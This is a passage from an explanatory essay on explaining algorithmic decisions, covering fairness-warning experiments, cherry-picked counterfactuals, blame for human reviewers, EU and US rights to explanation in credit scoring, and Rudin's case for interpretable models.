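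Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. Those who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed, but those who understood the measures better were not. Even after using the dashboard, participants had a median score of only 43.2% on a test of understanding. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. People already familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard well, but their test scores were barely higher.

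Participants could succeed without much understanding because they only had to find the group with the worst score. Verheyden and colleagues warn that harder tasks, such as choosing between measures or justifying a decision, may require more understanding.

Neither experiment tested whether a warning about bias makes people's own decisions fairer. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report that it does. They asked 48 Americans without special expertise to grant or deny parole, using profiles based on COMPAS data. They adjusted the profiles so that reoffending was equally common among black and white people and among men and women. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased, against which ethnic group,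 and how much each input contributed.

For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between decisions about black and white candidates, and between decisions about men and women. Both gaps were smallest when people saw the chart. But they also made more decisions in that condition, which alone makes such gaps smaller. When someone makes only eight decisions, four about each race, a single mistake changes their accuracy for one race by 25 percentage points. The last column below gives the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, about as often as the participants were.

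| | Decisions per person | Gap by race (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | about 27 |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | about 19 |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | about 14 |

In all three conditions, the measured gaps are no larger than chance would produce. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found that differences in the number of decisions had no significant effect. But on these figures, the improvement could come entirely from the larger number of decisions.

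The participants also had no real bias to catch. The researchers had set the recommendations to be right half the time for every group and generated the bias charts at random. The experiment can therefore show how people react to a warning about bias, but not whether they can use one to correct a biased model.

The most important factor seems to be whether the explanation is about fairness. The participants in the bar exam study had plenty of information, but it was about the candidates and the model's average accuracy. The dashboard compared how the model treated different groups, and most users could find the worst result if they took their time. A loan officer with a few minutes for each file may not be able to do that.

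Even a correct warning about groups may not help with an individual decision. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, the model wrongly refused 20% of the reliable borrowers in group A and 5% of those in group B. An officer who knew this might want to give refused applicants from group A a second chance. But in both groups, 80% of the people the model refused would default, so a refused applicant from group A is no more likely to be reliable than one from group B. To find the reliable ones, the officer needs to know why the model refused each person. None of these experiments tested Baum and colleagues' proposal directly by giving reviewers a biased model's true reasons and measuring whether they overruled the right decisions.

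### How explanations can hide discrimination

The bar exam study used accurate information to hide a model's real basis. A company could do the same with counterfactual explanations, because many different changes to an application may each be enough to reverse a decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob refuses Alice a loan. He tells her she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own standard he should have given her the one about her sex.

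Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if a better one was available under the provider's own criterion. A provider can avoid being caught by changing the criterion after seeing the results. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. She would have got the loan as a man earning €28,000, or as a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. The first alternative changes two inputs and the second three, so the first is better if the criterion is the fewest changes. But on a common measure of distance, the second is slightly closer to her real application, at 1.025 against 1.044. A bank that wanted to hide the role of sex could give her the second explanation and claim that it had always used distance.

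Even an auditor with the provider's code may miss this. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who claimed to give explanations that needed the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked the first 10 people would have found nothing wrong, but a better explanation existed for 8 of the first 100. Chance can also hide the selection, because many search methods start from random values and give different results each time. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, a search that avoided sensitive inputs produced explanations that needed fewer changes on average than those from an unrestricted search.

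Earlier research on "fairwashing", or making a model look fairer than it is, concentrated on other kinds of explanation. A developer can train a surrogate that copies most of a model's decisions but looks fair. Researchers also built models that discriminated against real people but looked unbiased when examined with LIME and SHAP. Such a model detects the often unrealistic applications that these methods generate for testing and applies a harmless rule to them, while applying a discriminatory rule to real applications.

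Since then, researchers have proposed ways to detect fairwashing, such as checking whether a surrogate copies the model equally well for different groups. But all surrogates are imperfect, so some difference between groups is normal, and Hinns and colleagues report that nobody can completely rule out fairwashing. Cherry-picking is even harder to detect because each explanation selected is true. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend making providers follow a standard, reproducible procedure instead of relying on auditors to spot manipulation afterwards.

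If auditors with the code can miss cherry-picking, a loan officer who sees one explanation per applicant has little chance of noticing it. The bank can partly protect its officers by running its own tests, as it did when it replaced the postcode and the score rose from 0.30 to 0.60. For that test, it did not depend on the developer to choose the explanation.

### Automation bias and the moral crumple zone

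Reviewers may also fail to use a good explanation because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. In the bar exam study, participants agreed with the model 73.9% of the time, though some knew little about it beyond who had built it. Explanations can strengthen this tendency. Daish and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people accepted AI advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but were no more accurate. Their own bias charts did not significantly change how often participants agreed with the recommendations (58.9% without the chart and 56.6% with it).

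This creates a difficulty for Baum and colleagues, whose condition requires only that reviewers be in a position to know what they are doing. An officer who has the reason on the screen but stopped reading explanations months ago meets that condition. Blaming the officer seems fair if the officer was lazy, but much less fair if the bank allows two minutes per file and questions every decision to overrule a score.

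Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated decision takes the blame despite having had little control over the decision. This protects the technology and the company behind it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, draw on Elish to argue that users of such systems may take on developers' responsibility because the users are close to the harmful decision.

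Baum and colleagues see that closeness as an advantage. They argue that when many people contributed to a harm, a human reviewer provides at least one "easily detectable and plausible candidate" for responsibility. In the case of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, they call the operator on board the most salient candidate, though not the only one. But being easy to identify doesn't make someone responsible. By their own argument, a reviewer who could not have known that a recommendation was discriminatory is not responsible for the discrimination. A bank that puts an uninformed officer between the model and the applicant has therefore created a crumple zone, and a misleading explanation makes this worse because the officer then appears to have been informed.

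### Whom people blame

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people judge reviewers harshly, especially those who disagree with an AI system that turns out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, two groups, of 652 and 682 people, read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or cancer.

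In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided against the radiologist when the story did not mention AI. Half did when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it, even though the radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants were more lenient when they were given information about the AI's errors. When both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided against the radiologist from a half to a third.

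A later experiment varied whether a radiologist read a scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes the case: an AI system correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors each read one of two versions. Among those told that the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The figure was about 53% among those told that the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

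The bank could borrow this procedure and have officers record their own view of an application before they see the score. This would give them some protection from unfair blame and might also reduce automation bias, since they would have their own judgement to compare with the model's. But it would take longer, and it would not show whether the officer or the model was right when they disagreed.

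Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice before a patient was harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American experiments and write that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting such advice. They ask whether this is also true in countries where court-appointed experts, not jurors, determine liability.

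If people judge loan officers in the same way, the officers have a strong reason to confirm low scores. If an officer overrules a score of 0.30 and the borrower defaults, the officer has contradicted the model and been wrong. Wrongly confirming a refusal carries little risk, because the bank never learns that the applicant would have repaid. Better explanations will not help much if officers expect to be punished for acting on them.

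Other experiments suggest that decision-makers cannot shift much responsibility to the AI system that advised them. In a 2025 experiment, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* asked people to divide responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a scale where 50 meant equal shares and lower numbers meant that the decision-maker bore more. When decision-makers had followed advice to act for others' benefit, people assigned slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to AI advisers, with average ratings of 37.5 for human advice and 35.0 for AI advice.

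Developers don't necessarily escape blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), average blame for the human fell from 88 in one condition to 36 in another, while blame for the AI system rose from 49 to 68. Blame for the developer was high in both, at 78 and 82. In a separate comparison, people blamed the human and the AI slightly less when the scenario included the developer. This suggests that people may blame a reviewer slightly more when the developer isn't mentioned.

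### Do explanations let developers off?

Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations can direct blame away from developers. People tend to blame those who act for bad reasons, so a model that appears to give reasons may itself seem to deserve blame. A counterfactual explanation can also make the affected person seem to have been in control. If a bank tells applicants that they would have got the loan with more collateral, others may think they should have provided it, even if they could not.

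Developers could exploit both effects, since they often choose what the explanations contain. Lima and colleagues add that in American employment law, victims of disparate treatment have to prove it. Explanations that seem to help them do so still leave the burden on people who neither control nor understand the model.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) then tested part of this argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines*. In the first of three experiments, 209 people read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. The system gave no explanation, explained that Taylor lacked experience, or explained that Taylor was a woman. Participants blamed the AI, its developer and the company that used it about as much when the explanation was lack of experience as when there was none. The sexist explanation increased blame for the AI's developer and the company but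 not for the AI.

The second experiment, with 406 people, concerned a hospital whose AI system classed a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. A discriminatory explanation again increased blame for the developer. Blame for the hospital depended more on whether the patient died.

These results count against the prediction that explanations by themselves shift blame to the machine. They also support part of Baum and colleagues' argument, since an explanation that exposed discrimination led people to blame the humans more. But in these scenarios the AI system made the decision and the "user" was an organisation, so the results don't show how people would judge a reviewer like Herbert. Participants also did not say how much they blamed Taylor or the patient, so the worry about affected persons remains unresolved.

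The results also show why a company might cherry-pick explanations. A harmless explanation did not reduce the blame on the developer and the company compared with no explanation, but a discriminatory one increased it. If Taylor's sex had been the real reason, citing her lack of experience instead would have spared them the extra blame.

This criticism narrows Baum and colleagues' argument but does not refute it. They ask when a reviewer deserves blame, while Lima and colleagues ask whom people will blame and how companies might take advantage of that. Herbert can become responsible for following a discriminatory recommendation without reducing the developer's responsibility for the model. Baum and colleagues accept that companies may share responsibility, and point out that a reviewer who sees the reasons for a recommendation is well placed to notice a developer's mistakes. The risk of companies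 taking advantage is greatest when the developer supplies both the model and the explanation, because the knowledge that would make the reviewer blameworthy then comes from an interested party.

The loan officer's responsibility therefore depends on what the screen showed. An officer who saw only the score of 0.30 could not have known what was wrong with it. One who saw the contributions of income and postcode should have asked about the postcode, but could not have known about the early repayment. One who saw that early repayment had lowered the score, and had the time and authority to act, would be to blame for confirming the refusal. The developer would be to blame in all three cases.

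## What explanation is the affected person owed?

A loan officer sees the applicant's score, but a refused applicant may see only a letter and has to judge from that letter whether there is anything to complain about. The leading European Union case on what else an affected person can demand began with a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month.

### A good score and a refused contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer known as CK. A phone company refused to sign or extend a contract with her because an automated assessment had rated her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in such assessments, carried out the assessment.

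CK turned to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right to this when an organisation makes automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. It had told her little beyond a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

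A federal court ruled against the company in October 2019, and the ruling became final. The City Council of Vienna was supposed to enforce it, but decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling. She sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court asked an expert what the company ought to disclose. The expert listed the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

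She had good reason to want a check, because the information she had received showed a very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The company seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one the operator relied on.

### What the judges required

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much the company had to explain. The CJEU began with the purpose of the right. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Where it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. The judges reasoned that people cannot use these rights properly if they don't understand why the decision went against them. In paragraph 57 they concluded that the GDPR gives people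 "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

The next five paragraphs of the judgment set out what the explanation must contain:

- The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data (paragraph 58).
- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible (59).
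- The company should find a simple way to convey its reasoning or criteria, and need not disclose the whole algorithm (60).
- People must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the complexity of the operations does not excuse it from explaining (61).
- A national court could find it sufficient to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result (62).

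The last of these is a counterfactual explanation. The formula on the expert's list would not have been enough by itself, and the CJEU did not adopt the rest of the list as minimum requirements.

Paragraph 61 mentions only which data the company used, so it is unclear whether the company must also explain how it used them. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that people must also be able to understand how the company used their data. The press release is not binding, but paragraph 58 supports it by calling for an account of principles, which a list of inputs hardly provides. A bank that told the applicant "we used your income, postcode and credit history" would probably not have explained enough.

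Under the ruling, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain to CK how it had arrived at the profile the operator used, and why that profile differed from the good score it had reported to her. The CJEU only interprets EU law, so the Vienna court had to apply the ruling to her case.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a business secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot exclude access in advance for all such cases. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies when the information contains other people's personal data.

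In the loan case, the bank therefore could not end the discussion by saying that the model belonged to the developer. The applicant might never see the training data, but an official could inspect them and notice that the code "closed" covered two kinds of loan. The model's parameters would be much less useful to the official, since even the developer's engineers cannot read them.

### Can a post-hoc explanation describe the procedure "actually applied"?

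Dun & Bradstreet may not have used a black-box model. The expert expected the company to have a formula, a value for each factor and ranges of data that received the same value, which suggests something close to a scorecard. If so, the CJEU was dealing with a company that could explain its score but chose not to. The judges did not have to decide what happens when a company is willing to explain but nobody can read the model's rules.

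With a neural network, the "procedure" could mean the process around the model, such as which data went in, which version produced the score, where the threshold was and who reviewed the result. The bank can describe all of this accurately. But it could also mean the rule that led from the applicant's data to 0.30, and nobody can state that rule.

Post-hoc explanations approach that rule from outside the model, some more closely than others. If the bank described a surrogate model, it would be describing an imitation of its own model, and so a procedure it had never applied. This is uncomfortably like CK's complaint. Shapley values come from running the real model, but two honest banks could explain the same score differently if they chose different comparison groups.

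A counterfactual is a stronger candidate because it reports the actual model's output. The bank can run the model on the same application with a typical postcode and tell the applicant that the score would have been 0.60. Paragraph 62 therefore suits opaque models well, although a statement about one altered application barely counts as a "principle".

The judgment can support a lenient or a strict rule for such models. The lenient rule requires only a true counterfactual, which nearly any model can provide because it can be rerun with changed inputs. Under the strict rule, a bank that cannot state its principles is breaking the law, however complex its model, and must use one it can explain. Paragraph 62 would make little sense if the judges had meant to require an account of the model's internal rules, so courts will probably accept counterfactuals. They could still require that the explanation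 come from the version that scored the applicant and cover the inputs that made the most difference. The second requirement would matter in the loan case, because the bank's tests did not vary the early repayment.

### When the score counts as the decision

The right that CK relied on applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". To argue that it does not apply, a bank might say that its loan officer made the decision, and a scoring company might say that it only supplied a number.

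The CJEU had already considered the scoring company's argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, 7 December 2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A consumer whose credit application had failed because of a SCHUFA score asked for information about the logic behind the score and for the data to be erased. A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing a score was itself an automated decision.

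The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges noted that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They also saw a risk that companies could get around Article 22 if only the bank's final step counted. The bank would then have to explain a score it had not calculated, while SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, would owe no explanation. As in the later Munich case about Google's summaries, the court treated the risk that nobody would be accountable as a reason to hold someone responsible.

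In the loan case, the bank runs the model itself, so the bank owes the applicant an explanation. If the developer instead ran the model and sold the bank a score for each applicant, the developer would be in SCHUFA's position and could owe the applicant an explanation directly.

The loan officer's review makes it less clear whether the applicant has this right to an explanation. SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, and a court might not treat a score as the decision when the same bank produces and reviews it. The reasoning seems to carry over, though, since an officer who confirms every low score protects the applicant no more than a bank that follows every SCHUFA score. The bank's own records would be the best evidence. If officers overruled 2 of the last 1,000 low scores, the bank drew strongly on the model, regardless of its written procedures. If they overruled 300, the bank could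 argue that people made the decisions, and the applicant might then lose the right.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, which does not depend on how much the officer contributed. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk AI system, so the right still applies when a human reviews the decision. The system must be of a kind listed in Annex III of the Act, excluding those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, includes credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses.

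The deployer owes the explanation, so in the loan case the applicant would ask the bank, not the developer. The bank would have to explain clearly what role the AI system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. It could easily explain that the model gave a score of 0.30, below the threshold of 0.55, and that an officer who could have overruled the score confirmed it. The "main elements" are harder to identify. If the score was the main element, the bank might say that reporting it is enough, and the applicant would know no more than when the case began.

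BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues for a more demanding reading of Article 86. It says the article should be interpreted in the light of CK's case, so that an explanation lets people recognise discrimination, biased data or a lack of human oversight and complain to a regulator. BEUC also wants companies to explain without waiting for a request, and to give reasons whenever they decline. The purpose of the right supports this reading, but the wording of Article 86 supports it less, because the role of a system in a decision is a narrower subject than the procedure and principles actually applied to someone's data.

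Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. SCHUFA suggests that the GDPR applies if the officer merely confirms scores, but if the officer really weighs each case, the GDPR right may not apply and Article 86 could apply instead.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

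In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act, postponing the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not change or postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in a different chapter. That right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that provisions without a date of their own apply from the same day.

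On paper, the applicant already has the right to an explanation. But that right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The bank could argue that no credit-scoring model is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could answer that the list in Annex III already exists, and that legislators chose not to postpone this right when they postponed so much else.

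Another change in the same regulation favours the bank. Under the new Article 111(2), if a high-risk system dates from before the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to the companies that supply or use it only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption covers the whole Act, including Article 86. According to a recital, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. A bank that bought an unchanged copy in 2029 of a model first sold in 2027 might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86. The regulation does not specify whether retraining a model on new loans counts as a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

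BEUC expects people who receive an unsatisfactory explanation to complain to a national supervisory authority, but the Future of Privacy Forum reports that several countries have yet to appoint theirs. For now, an applicant in the EU has a much firmer claim under the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that turn down an application to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so a letter that said only "your score was 0.30" would break the rule.

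The duty does not depend on whether a person or a machine decided, so the loan officer's involvement is irrelevant. In other ways it requires less than European law does. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the lender must give the principal reasons, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to repaying a loan. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If the bank knew that early repayment had lowered the score and listed it as a reason, the applicant would at least be puzzled enough to ask. If it wrote only "credit history", the applicant would probably assume a missed payment was to blame.

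The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons. They may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with the average of all applicants. This choice can change the reasons in the letter, just as it changes Shapley values. For example, if the bank compared the applicant with someone on the same income, the letter would no longer list income as a reason.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models. The circular is guidance that the Bureau's later leadership can withdraw, but the requirement to give specific reasons is in the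 Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which only Congress can change.

### The Houston teachers

The US Constitution also bars public bodies from taking away someone's property without due process, which includes a fair chance to contest the decision. A secure public job can count as property. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers used this rule to challenge a score they could not check.

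The school district rated teachers partly with a statistical model that estimated how much each of them had contributed to pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over a low rating. The software company SAS, which provided the model, kept its methods secret, and the district did not verify the scores itself. The teachers argued, among other things, that nobody could contest a score without being able to recalculate it.

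The federal judge rejected the argument that using such scores was irrational, but allowed the due process claim to go to trial. Anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and the teachers had no meaningful way to find out. If the district could not give teachers a fair process while the method stayed secret, the remedy was to stop using the scores for such decisions, not to make SAS reveal its secrets. The district settled later that year, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

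CK and the teachers faced the same difficulty, but the courts treated the trade secret differently. The CJEU would have an official examine it and decide how much to disclose. The Houston judge let the company keep it and questioned the decisions that depended on it. The Houston approach may work better for a black-box model, because an official who cannot read the model has little to disclose, whereas a public body can always stop dismissing people because of the model's scores. The refused applicant could not rely on the Houston case, though, because due process binds the state and the bank is a private company.

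### What an explanation is for

These laws grant different things because lawmakers wrote them for different purposes. In 2022, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended the right to explanation on the basis of "informed self-advocacy". She argues that people have to live with institutions that make important decisions about them, so they need to understand enough to look after their own interests. Huang and Grote (2026) report in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that Vredenburgh treats the ability to contest decisions as central to self-advocacy. Other writers derive the right to an explanation from the right to contest, much as the CJEU did.

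Some critics, according to Huang and Grote, argue that the right to an explanation demands far more openness from algorithms than anyone expects of service industries, public policy or even good science. A loan officer who refused someone on a hunch could not have fully explained the decision either. The objection is fair for decisions for which nobody ever gave reasons, but it is weak for lending. American law already required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit when people and scorecards made the decisions, so a bank that raises this objection about its neural network is asking for an exemption from an existing rule.

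Grote and a co-author raise a different objection, that people need statistical training and knowledge of the field to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly. The CJEU's rule against giving a formula as the explanation partly answers this objection. But a simpler explanation leaves more out, and what it omits may be the part that was wrong.

If people are not owed an account of the mechanism, they might be owed a justification for using the model at all. Huang and Grote use "justification" to mean reasons that concern the model as a whole, such as evidence that it is reliable and fair. Experts produce that evidence by testing the model, and the public is entitled to know that they have tested it and that the results meet proper standards. People rely on science in much the same way, without repeating the experiments. On this view, it hardly matters that nobody can read the model's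 internal rules, because its record shows whether it works.

But as the refused loan shows, a good record does not rule out a mistake about one person. Dishaw, a philosopher whom Huang and Grote cite, holds that a justification must include the reasons for the particular decision. Even those who use "justification" more narrowly need some other way to catch mistakes about individuals.

Huang and Grote define "contestability" as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. This usually requires less information than explaining how the model works. An applicant who finds that the bank recorded the wrong income can have the decision reopened without knowing anything about neural networks. The amount of information needed depends on what went wrong.

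| Possible fault | What would reveal it | Does the GDPR provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank recorded the wrong income | The data that the bank used | Yes, and the applicant can have them corrected |
| The bank used an outdated version of the model | A record of which version gave the score | Probably, as part of the procedure actually applied |
| The model counted early repayment as a bad sign | An explanation that covers that input | Only if the bank's explanation includes it |
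| The postcode stood in for ethnicity | Refusals and errors compared across groups | Probably not, because the explanation concerns one person's data |

The table also gives a reason to require both justification and contestability. Huang and Grote point out that a person who contests a decision has to find the error, whereas developers and deployers have to show that a model is reliable. An applicant can easily find a wrong income figure but cannot compare the model's decisions across ethnic groups. A right to contest is therefore a poor substitute for proper testing, and a bank should not be able to defend a discriminatory model by saying that nobody it refused had complained.

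Counterfactuals, the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, are not well suited to contesting decisions either. Huang and Grote find them inefficient for detecting errors in data or computation. Counterfactuals are better for "recourse", showing people what to change so that a later application succeeds. The applicant who learns that a typical postcode would have raised the score to 0.60 knows that moving house might help, but has no evidence that the bank made a mistake.

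Huang and Grote propose letting people test the model themselves. The applicant could submit a limited number of altered applications and see the results. Applicants know their own histories better than the bank does, and may suspect an entry that no tester would think of changing. If the applicant removed the early repayment and the score went up, the bank would have to explain why. But with only a few attempts, most people would try a higher income, more savings or a different address, and would leave the early repayment in because they believed it counted in their favour.

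## Should decisions about people be left to models no one can read?

If applicants could test the model, as Huang and Grote propose, they would still be looking for faults in something nobody can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should avoid this problem by building interpretable models for any decision that could seriously harm someone, rather than building black-box models and explaining them afterwards.

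### Explanations that cannot be fully accurate

Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations applies most directly to surrogates, which are readable imitations of a model. If a surrogate matched the model in every case, a bank could use the surrogate instead. So if the bank still needs the black-box model, the surrogate must differ from it in some cases. If the two agree on 90% of applications, one explanation in ten is false, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

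A surrogate can also match a model's predictions without using the same inputs. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record, both correlated with race, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A surrogate could reproduce most of its predictions with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black", even though the model never used race. Rudin thinks ProPublica's journalists wrongly assumed that the inputs were the same when they fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on it. The error rates they published for each group don't rely on that conclusion. Rudin would call the results of such methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

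Explanations of a model's decisions can also vary materially after small changes to the data or the sampling, according to research cited in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*. Two people with nearly identical credit applications might therefore get refusal letters that give different reasons.

The argument is weaker against counterfactual explanations, because they come from running the real model. But Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person, and that the bank's data may not show which changes would be easy for a particular applicant.

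### Why a simple model may be just as accurate

Many people accept black-box models because they assume that readable ones predict less well. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data that fit in a table with meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments. For such data, many different models often predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why some of those models are likely to be simple:

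1. Records never contain everything that determines an outcome. Of two borrowers with identical applications, one may default after falling ill. Statisticians call this noise.
2. Noise makes a model's error vary more from one sample of borrowers to the next. A very flexible model can fit the accidents in its training data, such as who happened to fall ill, and then do badly on new borrowers.
3. The developer therefore restricts the search to less flexible models. Within this smaller class, a larger share of the models perform about as well as the best one.
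4. If there are many good models, some of them sit in clusters that make nearly the same predictions. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones, much as a staircase can follow a slope, so a cluster is likely to contain a simple model that is about as accurate as the rest.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) develops the mathematics for the steps about noise, and *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) does so for the last step. The proofs need assumptions, and the 2019 paper acknowledges that it is generally hard to prove that an interpretable model exists among the good ones. As a practical check, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests first running many different algorithms on the data. If they all perform about the same, there are probably many good models, and it is worth searching for a simple one.

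The search itself can be difficult. One method looks for the set of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If the penalty per rule, λ, is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible set of rules could take impractically long, but an algorithm called CORELS found the best list for the COMPAS data from Broward County in under a minute. Its three rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

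Rudin reports that the three rules are about as accurate on those data as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff make a typing error in 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin adds that COMPAS is probably opaque only because its owner keeps it secret. A company that charges for each prediction has little reason to publish a model so simple that customers could apply it themselves.

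### What recent comparisons show

Some studies of credit data support Rudin. In *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained three models on loans that the online platform Lending Club issued up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. The most accurate was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which, like the pneumonia model described earlier, adds up a separate curve for each input. Its AUC was 0.674, compared with 0.669 for XGBoost, a black-box method that combines many decision trees, and 0.665 for logistic regression. The EBM did nearly as well with only about 10 of the 87 inputs. However, the study used a single dataset, and the researchers did not tune the models extensively.

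*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an EBM with nine alternatives at detecting heart disease from survey answers. The EBM scored 0.8430 and the best alternatives 0.8439 and 0.8440, differences within the 0.005 margin the researchers set in advance. The EBM also made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one of the neural networks took about 19 minutes.

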